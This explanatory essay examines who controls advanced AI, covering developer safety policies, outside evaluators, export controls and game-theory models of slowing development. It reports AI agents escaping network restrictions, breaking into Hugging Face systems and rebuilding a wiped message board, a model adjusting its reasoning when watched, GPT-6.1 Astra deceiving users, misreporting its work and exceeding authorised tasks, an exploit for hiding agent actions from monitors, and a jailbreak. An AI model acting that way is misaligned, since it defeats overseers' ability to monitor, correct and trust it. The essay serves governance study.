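# Who Controls Advanced AI: Governments, Companies, Markets and Polycentric Decision-Making

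## What does it mean to control an advanced AI system?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or the larger Claude models from Anthropic. A developer is a company that trains a frontier model and decides on its release. A deployer is an organisation that uses a developer's model in its own products or decisions, such as a bank that uses one to screen loan applications. Most frontier developers are American, so most of the recent tests of who controls the technology have taken place in the United States.

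Private companies rarely hold so much of a technology this important to states. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, contrasts AI with the internet, which began in 1969 as ARPANET, a US Defense Department project. Federal agencies defined the protocols, universities built the technical foundations, and companies worked within a framework the state had designed. Companies built the framework for large language models themselves, and industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable models of 2024, according to a Stanford count that Kim cites. Governments in that position know less about where the technology is going and have less influence over it. Kim does not conclude that governments must build their own models. When genetically modified crops arrived in the 1990s, governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply and who had to show that they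 were safe, without running competing research programmes.

The question of control became urgent in 2026, partly because of what the models did. Between May and July, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) got past network restrictions during tests at OpenAI and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that no human directed the individual steps. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, though *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprinted Axios column, adds that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. That same day Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for legislation to slow the development of the most advanced AI in *We Must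 Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giants can afford and startups cannot.

### Authority, control and accountability

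Formal authority is the legal right to decide, whether or not its holder can exercise it in practice. Effective control is the practical ability to bring about, block or reverse a decision in time to change the outcome. A hospital's medical director may have formal authority to switch off a diagnostic model but lack effective control because she learns of its errors only after the patients have gone home. Conversely, an engineer with the right password can halt a training run even when only the board has the authority to do so.

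Rosenbacke and colleagues define control by asking what particular people can do. It exists where identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, and prevent, interrupt or constrain the action "while intervention can still alter the outcome". Warning, auditing and publishing a report do not qualify on their own. The condition about time is easy to underrate. If a system changes faster than the people in charge can assess it, they may keep every formal power and have no practical use for any of them. (The remedies that the four researchers propose, among them an outside supervisor who can halt a release, are a separate matter from the definition, and three of the four work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.)

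They also make accountability part of control, so a person who can stop a system controls it only if they have something to lose by failing to stop it. That seems right as an ideal, but it is better to keep the two apart when describing the present situation, because a company can have the power to stop a release and owe no outsider an explanation for going ahead. Their definition is also mostly about stopping, but whoever can choose when to start a training run already has a good deal of power over what everyone else will have to react to.

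Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose a consequence for it. Without the possibility of a consequence, the duty to explain is only answerability, a distinction Rosenbacke and colleagues take from the theory of public accountability. The heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House on 29 September. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) points out that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. A board can dismiss a chief executive, so consequences are possible, but they can come only from inside the company whose decision is in question.

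The same paper also distinguishes technical control, which is whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop an AI system, from institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should. Both failed in the OpenAI incident. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody grasped its wider significance until an audit in July. This was an institutional failure, because the company had evidence of the problem for about two months without responding adequately. The technical failure was that OpenAI tried to stop the behaviour by rebuilding the service the agents had been using and wiping their message board, but the agents built a new board within days of the evaluations restarting.

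Technical control is also hard to measure. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports OpenAI's results from an internal test of computer use, in which the share of misaligned outcomes (roughly, cases of the model doing what it should not) fell from 18.8 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 percent with GPT-6 Astra. But in tests of Astra's ability to evade oversight, OpenAI found its written reasoning harder to monitor, because the model had begun to detect when someone was watching and adjust its explanations. Together, these results don't show whether Astra's overseers are better or worse off.

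### Six decisions

Nobody controls "AI" in general. People control particular decisions about it, and six of them matter most:

1. whether to train a model, and how fast;
2. whether to release it, and to whom;
3. the terms on which others may use it;
4. whether to use it in a particular case;
5. whether to withdraw it or shut it down;
6. who answers for harm.

A party may be able to start an action, block it, or only object to it. Blocking an action means stopping it even when others want to go ahead. A party that can only object may warn, ask or protest, but then has to wait for someone else to act. Independent evaluators are mostly in this position today, because they can examine a system and warn about it but cannot stop anything.

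Outsiders see less of AI companies' decisions about training than of their other decisions. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported Anthropic's latest delay on 30 November. The blog post Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes the company's dates, a postponement of "at least six weeks, from November to January", and objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the run begin. The blogger still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had disclosed one in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. The law can therefore punish Anthropic for misleading investors about the delay, but this doesn't let anyone else decide how long the delay should last. A chip supplier could block a training run by refusing to sell. Amodei has suggested that the government should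 have the authority to block one too, which implies that it doesn't clearly have that authority already.

A developer also starts a model's release and may choose who gets access. *Who Governs the Machine?*, Fried's report for the Hudson Institute, recounts that Anthropic limited access to its Mythos Preview model in April because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a restricted group of approved partners while federal agencies ran security evaluations, and OpenAI complied. Formally, a request is only an objection, but it can work as a block when the party making it holds other powers, and this administration had cut off access to two Anthropic models only days earlier.

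A developer and a large customer can each block the other's preferred terms of use by walking away from the contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful military purpose, but Anthropic would not lift its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Fried acknowledges the merit of the Pentagon's argument that a supplier that may suspend service on its own reading of a contract holds some of the operational authority that normally belongs to elected leaders and military commanders. Anthropic answers that a developer cannot disclaim responsibility for what customers do with its systems.

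Control over use in a particular case is different, because the developer often knows too little to decide, for example, whether a payment should go out or a patient should move up the list. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, argues that the final say over such actions belongs to the deployer, who knows the local rules and contracts and will bear the consequences. Leaving it to the developer risks what Wang calls "authority without consequence". Wang accepts, however, that developers should keep strong authority over dangerous capabilities, which they often see first. The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility in a similar way for high-risk systems. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer must assign the oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs. The developer can still block some uses by training a model to refuse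 certain tasks or by closing a customer's account. The people affected, such as borrowers or patients, can usually only object.

The US government showed the most power over withdrawing models after their release. Anthropic released two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 9 June. Three days later the government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals worldwide, including its own non-citizen employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its customers by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The number of people affected therefore depended on the company's technical control as well as the government's order. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model in this way, because its developer has published the trained parameters for anyone with the hardware to run, and the copies can't be recalled. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate from September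 that open-weight models trailed the leading closed American ones by just over four months. If that is about right, a government that shuts down a closed model may be able to keep that product unavailable indefinitely, but people may get similar capabilities from an open-weight model within months.

The question of who answers for harm comes up last, after someone has been hurt. The process starts with a claim or an investigation, and a contract clause that shifts liability or a law that grants immunity can block it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an identifiable person behind every consequential decision, and reject "the organisation" as an answer. They concede that a complex failure will not always trace back to one decision or one person. Many cases are like this when a model passes through several companies before it reaches the person it harms.

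A hypothetical release shows how a party can hold one of these powers without the others. A developer finishes a model in March and plans to sell it from June. The cloud company that rented out the chips could have blocked the project by refusing, but did not. In May, outside evaluators find that the model helps novices break into hospital networks. Their contract lets them write to the board, which reads their letter but keeps the June date. An official asks for a month's delay but has no statute to require it, and the developer agrees to two weeks. A hospital group then buys the model to rank referral letters by urgency, on terms that require a doctor to confirm each ranking. The doctor on duty may overrule any ranking, but 900 letters arrive in an eight-hour shift, about one every half minute, and she confirms nearly all of them unread. In September the group notices that the model has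 been ranking one kind of cancer too low and switches it off within the hour, too late for patients who have already waited three months. The developer cites the contract, the hospital cites the doctor's confirmations, and the doctor cites the 900 letters. Each has given an explanation, but whether any of them is accountable depends on whether a court or regulator can make one of them pay damages or change its practices.

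### Who takes part

Real cases have a larger cast than that. For models that American companies build, it includes:

- The executive branch, meaning the president and the departments, which buys models, controls exports and can exclude a supplier from government work.
- Legislatures, which can turn a request into a legal duty. In December 2026 Congress had several AI bills and drafts in circulation, and some members wanted a compulsory "kill switch", but WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press story, found no clear consensus on what could pass.
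- Courts, which can suspend a government order or award damages, though only once somebody brings a case.
- Developers, who train the models, write the terms and usually know most about what the models can do.
- Suppliers of compute, the chips and data centres that developers need to train and run models, who can sell to one developer and not to another.
- Investors, who can withhold money, although Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that capital more often prices the speed than the risk.
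- Customers, deployers among them, who choose whose model to buy and what to do with it.
- Foreign states, which regulate their own markets while many of them depend on American models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes the matching dilemma for the country that builds them: the cyber capabilities that justify restricting a model are ones that its allies need for their own defence.

In polycentric governance, several partly independent decision-making centres take account of one another under some shared rules. Frontier AI clearly has several centres, but it is much less clear how far they share any rules.

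## What can a developer decide alone, and what can it not?

A developer writes most of the rules it follows when it releases a model. These rules are usually in a safety framework, a public document in which the company names the capabilities it considers dangerous and explains how it looks for them and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is useful to study because the company publishes the full text with a log of every change. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic's board can amend it.

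### Who signs off at Anthropic

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the company thinks a model calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic has four:

- a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons;
- a model that could replace the rare specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would need in order to develop new weapons of this kind;
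- a model with wide access to sensitive systems and enough capacity for deception that it could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe;
- a model that automates, or dramatically speeds up, research in fields such as AI itself.

Anthropic expects the sabotage problem to appear first inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with its successor's training or with evidence about its own safety.

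The research threshold is the hardest to define precisely. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power (more hardware multiplied by better algorithms), fitting two years of progress into one would bring about an 81-fold gain.

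In July Anthropic added that the threshold would not count as crossed if the overall rate of progress stayed constant or slowed, even if AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. It argued, fairly, that such a trend might well continue without accelerating. In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. METR and Anthropic may not be measuring the same thing. Still, under the July wording even a full doubling from AI tools wouldn't cross the threshold if other causes had slowed progress by as much. Anthropic sets the threshold, assesses whether it has been crossed and can change it. In February Anthropic (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed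 an earlier version of this threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like.

Anthropic's own experts test the models and draft a Risk Report, which sets out the dangers, the safeguards and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any release or further development that depends on it. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Risk Reports come out every three to six months rather than with each model, so Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model between reports.

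Anthropic created the Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to choose some of its directors and eventually a majority of them. Under the policy, the Trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. The Trust has to approve the report itself only if a "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, in which case the board must approve it too. A marginal risk argument is that a model adds little danger because rivals' models already pose the same danger.

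This could be a real block, because a company in a close race will be tempted by this argument. But the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls in interpreting the policy, and so presumably decides when the argument has played a "major role". Outside that situation, the Trust can stop a release only by replacing directors, who can then replace the chief executive, and by then the model will probably be on sale. The directors the Trust chooses, like their colleagues, also sit on the board of a company that needs revenue. The Trust therefore has considerable formal authority over who runs Anthropic but much less effective control over any one model.

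At least 200 Anthropic employees see the full Risk Report, and staff can report breaches anonymously. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep anyone from raising safety concerns in public. Outside review is required only when a report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi values these reports and says they often embarrass the companies that publish them. He doubts that requiring them by law would achieve much, because a developer could game the requirement if it wanted to. He points out that Anthropic already has a framework for complying with California's AI safety law that is separate from the policy it actually uses.

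### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, the policy contained a promise that would have hurt Anthropic to keep. Anthropic described it in 2024 as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", which applied whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, replaced this promise with two lists. One sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals, and the other sets out what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry list unilaterally.

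Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one careful company pauses while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened.

Anthropic's current policy still commits it to delay in two cases, both involving models past the research threshold. In the first case, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and it will delay until its own are at least as good.

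Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing in a close race against at least one careless rival. This is the most likely kind of race and the one in which a company loses most by delaying. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but every company has that freedom. It has moved many of its safety goals to a published roadmap. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic says that missing these goals would "reflect poorly" on it, but that they are not hard commitments.

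In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi complains that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. The best defence of the change is that a pledge the company expected to break under pressure gave those people false comfort. Anthropic must also now acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it thinks its own contribution is small. The new policy seems to me more honest but weaker.

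### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking abilities, giving access and usage credits to about 40 technology firms and selected institutions. A columnist in UN Today stressed that it did so with "no government mandate" and no international oversight. In a passage quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

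A non-binding plan from 2024 gives some idea of how Anthropic chooses partners. Anthropic wrote that it would judge them on their overall trustworthiness and on how beneficial their intended use was. However, the plan dealt with loosening safeguards for particular customers, not with deciding who gets access to a model at all. Both criteria leave nearly everything to the company's judgement. A hospital network or the operator of a small country's electricity grid might need to find weaknesses in its own systems as much as a large technology firm does, but it had no right to apply for access and nobody to appeal to.

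The restriction was probably still better than a general release. It gave the admitted firms time to repair their software before attackers had the same tool, and it cost Anthropic money. But it could only delay attackers' access, and the UN Today columnist thought open equivalents of such models might be less than a year away. Governments had no formal part in choosing which firms got access. In June Washington forced Anthropic to withdraw the successor model, which showed that a government could block access, but it did so after Anthropic had made its choices.

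### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model deceived users more than its predecessor did and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

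Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that OpenAI had reduced "model laziness", the tendency to give up on difficult tasks. This improvement caused part of the problem, because a model that persists with hard tasks may also keep going when it should stop and ask. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called this a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work to users.

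Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a power to stop as only a claim until it has been used or tested. OpenAI's power to stop its own releases meets that standard, since it gave up a flagship launch within weeks of the date. Outsiders still can't tell how risky a model must be before OpenAI stops its release. Earlier in September OpenAI had announced that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that model more likely than two older ones to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. OpenAI released it anyway. There may be a good reason to treat the two models differently, because a company can put a dangerous skill behind access controls, whereas a tendency to exceed instructions reaches every user. But that reasoning is OpenAI's own, and OpenAI also chooses which tests count.

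It is also unclear at what level the decision was made. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors, and the foundation's safety committee had authority to halt a release. On paper, this is a more direct power to block a release than any that Anthropic's Trust has. Neither Rai nor Mint mentions the committee in connection with Astra, and both rely on Jain for the reasons behind the decision.

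A company that shelves a release can still use the model internally. Jain told reporters that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which suggests a lower one for internal use. Internal use matters a good deal when one of the main dangers is a model that helps build its successor.

### Stopping a training run, and starting it again

OpenAI had meanwhile suspended the training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models for a different reason. On 20 September, a research model in training, which was supposed to work offline, got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, Mint reports. The model was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

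During the pause, OpenAI tightened its security, cut off internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of the rebuilt environments. It fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after the incident. The public learned of the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The detection was reassuring, at least compared with the months OpenAI took to understand the activity behind the Hugging Face attack. The two-hour gap between the alert and the stop is more worrying, because a group of fast agents can do a lot in that time. OpenAI decided by itself that the repairs were good enough to restart. The day before it announced the restart, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published weaknesses they had found during a pilot review earlier in the year.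 One was an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

### The pace of the industry

A developer can hold back a model, limit access to it or stop a training run without anyone's permission, but it can't make its rivals do the same. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that a company that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer.

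This was the problem behind Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September. In 2023, Amodei had thought a slowdown made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He changed his mind because AI was contributing more and more to its own development, and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what a misaligned group of agents might attempt. He now thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spent that time on alignment, the work of making models act as people intend.

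His plan had three steps. First, each developer would admit outside evaluators with access like an employee's. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that Anthropic had promised to let others watch it, which isn't the same as slowing down. Any agreement among competitors to slow down could breach antitrust law.

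Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details were unsettled. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the essay but said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Companies would then still be racing to develop those capabilities internally. Others in the industry preferred to get the engineering right and let auditors check it.

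Some employees had lost patience with this. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned days before the essay and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic to lead the stress-testing of its alignment work, said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

### What the embedded evaluators can do

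Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

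Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators study narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, though Anthropic later became more open in the talks. The companies also choose who reviews them. thezvi calls the original commitment excellent but thinks the companies have fallen short of the full access they promised.

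METR has told the public how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own progress, which Anthropic's rivals and regulators would want to know. Like other evaluators, METR can object to a developer's decisions but cannot block them. It can also make it possible to check whether a developer keeps a promise, though how useful that is depends on why the companies are racing.

### What has happened since October

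Anthropic went furthest. On 30 November it disclosed that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. The article adds that Anthropic now requires its most sensitive models to run on computers with tightly restricted access, and that small-scale research continued during the delay. The Straits Times reports that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that it had paused the general release of new frontier models.

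Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which work is exempt. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on everyone. The difference roughly suggests how much longer Anthropic would be willing to wait if its rivals had to wait too, though Amodei says it may lengthen its own period over time.

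The slowdown had limits. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Google did not visibly slow down either. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

### Two games

Game theory helps show what would have to change. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or continue without knowing the other's choice. The numbers represent how good each outcome is for the companies, not for society, with A's number first.

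| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by slowing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by slowing. A does better by continuing in either case, and so does B. They therefore get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both slowed.

Promises don't help here, because A still gains by continuing even if it is certain that B will slow. Somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance with a penalty for continuing. Any penalty above 1 is enough, because it brings the payoff of 4 below 3 and the payoff of 1 below 0. If inspectors catch only half of the violations, the penalty has to exceed 2. Evaluators can raise the chance of detection, but that changes the payoffs only if there is a penalty.

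The companies could cooperate without an outside enforcer if they face the same choice again and again, because each can threaten to stop cooperating once the other cheats. A cheat gains 1 today (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3), so cheating brings no net gain if each round has at least a one-in-three chance of being followed by another. Evaluators would then be valuable for letting each side see whether the other had cheated. But the threat fails if one company expects to use a short lead to build self-improving AI and leave the others behind for good. Amodei wants more time to deal with this same danger.

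Now suppose that slowing together is worth 4 to each company and continuing alone is worth only 3, perhaps because the leader fears losing control of what it builds. The other numbers stay the same. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or assurance game.

| Stag hunt | B slows | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A continues** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A's best choice is to do whatever it expects B to do. If each expects the other to slow, neither has a reason to cheat, but two companies that both want to slow down may still race because each suspects the other will continue. If B slows with probability *p*, slowing gives A an average payoff of 4*p*, and continuing gives 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Slowing is therefore better when *p* is above one half.

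Each company in this game needs only credible evidence that the other is more likely than not to slow, without any threat of punishment. Embedded evaluators might provide that evidence. Coordination gets harder with more companies. If a developer has four rivals who decide independently, and any one of them could spoil the result by continuing, each rival must be about 84 percent likely to slow for there to be a one-half chance that all four do.

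The companies' statements mostly fit the stag hunt. Quartz (2026) reported that in June two senior figures at Anthropic called for a coordinated way to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Anthropic would pause only if its frontier rivals verifiably did so too. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026) treats this condition with suspicion, but in a stag hunt a sincere company should make exactly this offer. In a prisoner's dilemma the offer would be worthless even if the condition were met, because a company whose rivals had all stopped would have the most to gain by continuing.

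Developers' actions are harder to explain with these games. Anthropic delayed its training run in November without any assurance that others would do the same, which is a mistake in both games as they stand. The most likely explanation is that slowing alone hurts a company less than the payoff of zero implies. Six weeks is a serious delay when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, but it doesn't put a company out of the race. A reputation for caution also has benefits. Amodei says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that those companies then become much more interested in adopting them.

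If slowing alone were worth 1.5 instead of 0, both companies in the stag hunt would slow, whatever each expected the other to do. In the prisoner's dilemma, one would slow and the other would continue, and neither would want to switch. Events in the autumn looked more like the second result, with Anthropic delaying and Google releasing models. This is only weak evidence about Google's motives, since Google may believe that its models are safe enough.

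Companies may also have different payoffs. If A has the payoffs of the stag hunt and B those of the original prisoner's dilemma, B will continue whatever A does, and A, knowing this, will continue too. One rival like B is enough to make assurance useless among the rest. Amodei's proposals to Congress suggest that he expects at least one, because they ask for authorities that can block training and release when a developer falls short of safety standards. No developer can block another's training or release, and even developers that want only assurance may need the government's permission to discuss a common pace.

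## What can the US executive branch make developers do?

Unlike a rival company, the US government can sometimes make an AI developer stop. No statute gives the president or the departments a general power to approve AI models before release. They rely instead on laws that Congress passed for other purposes, such as limiting exports and mobilising industry for war. They also rely on their influence as customers and on the companies' wish to stay on good terms with them.

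### Export controls

Export controls are government limits on which goods, software or services may go to foreign buyers. The Commerce Department runs most export controls on civilian products with military uses, mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can publish a rule for everyone or write privately to tell one company that a particular kind of sale now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to firms selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, often as a first step towards a public rule. In April 2025, for example, Commerce told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. By August, Nvidia had agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales in return for licences.

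Chip controls mostly hold back foreign developers, and affect American ones mainly when they want to build data centres abroad. Controls on models directly affect American developers by limiting whom they can serve.

The Biden administration tried to cover both with the AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, days before it left office. Close allies could have bought advanced chips with few limits, most other countries would have faced quotas, and China and other countries under US arms embargoes would have remained barred. Developers would also have needed a licence to send the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models to most countries. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". In July Trump told the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from hardware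 to applications, although the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) states that the packages must still comply with export controls.

In June 2026, thirteen months after announcing the end of the Diffusion Rule, the administration imposed a stricter control on two of Anthropic's models than any in the rule. The rule restricted copies of a model's parameters, but the new order restricted any access to the two models, even from allied countries. It came in a private letter and took effect the same evening, whereas the rule had given companies months to prepare. Both measures probably rested on the same 2018 Act, so a developer can't tell from the statute what it will be allowed to sell next year and has to guess what will worry the officials then in office.

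### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter cited national security but gave no specifics. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The order covered foreigners living in the United States because export law can treat giving technology to a foreign national there as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export").

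The American Conservative's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* reports that the White House feared users could bypass Anthropic's safeguards and find software vulnerabilities for large-scale cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. It mainly involved asking Fable 5 to read a codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other public models could find without a jailbreak. The government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

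This account comes from the company that lost the product, and Commerce had published no evidence to check it against. Anthropic's objection to the standard is stronger, because it doesn't depend on who was right about the demonstration. No developer can yet rule out every jailbreak. If one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, Anthropic argued, hardly any frontier model could stay on sale. The government might have replied that a gap in the safeguards matters more when the model is unusually good at hacking. But it would then have had to specify how much hacking ability is too much, and apply the same threshold to Anthropic's rivals.

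The legal basis is also uncertain. According to Just Security, Commerce most likely used its power to send "is informed" letters, which covers activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. That power seems ill-suited to a concern about software flaws. Just Security calls the order's breadth unprecedented and notes speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already designated a supply-chain risk. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the episode ended without a court ruling.

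All customers lost access to both models, but Americans lost it only because Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality. A bank in Frankfurt would have lost access anyway, because the ban included nationals of allied countries, as SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) notes. In late June, Commerce allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to certain trusted US organisations from the 28th, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), while European organisations still had to wait.

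PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that even before the order, Anthropic told the European Commission it needed US approval to share the earlier Mythos model. US officials were reluctant to let foreign governments have it, though the Commission had already obtained a comparable cyber model from OpenAI in May.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. In exchange, according to Frenkel and Swanson's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on standards for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic therefore took on duties that Congress had never enacted,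 and Commerce could enforce them by threatening to reimpose the controls.

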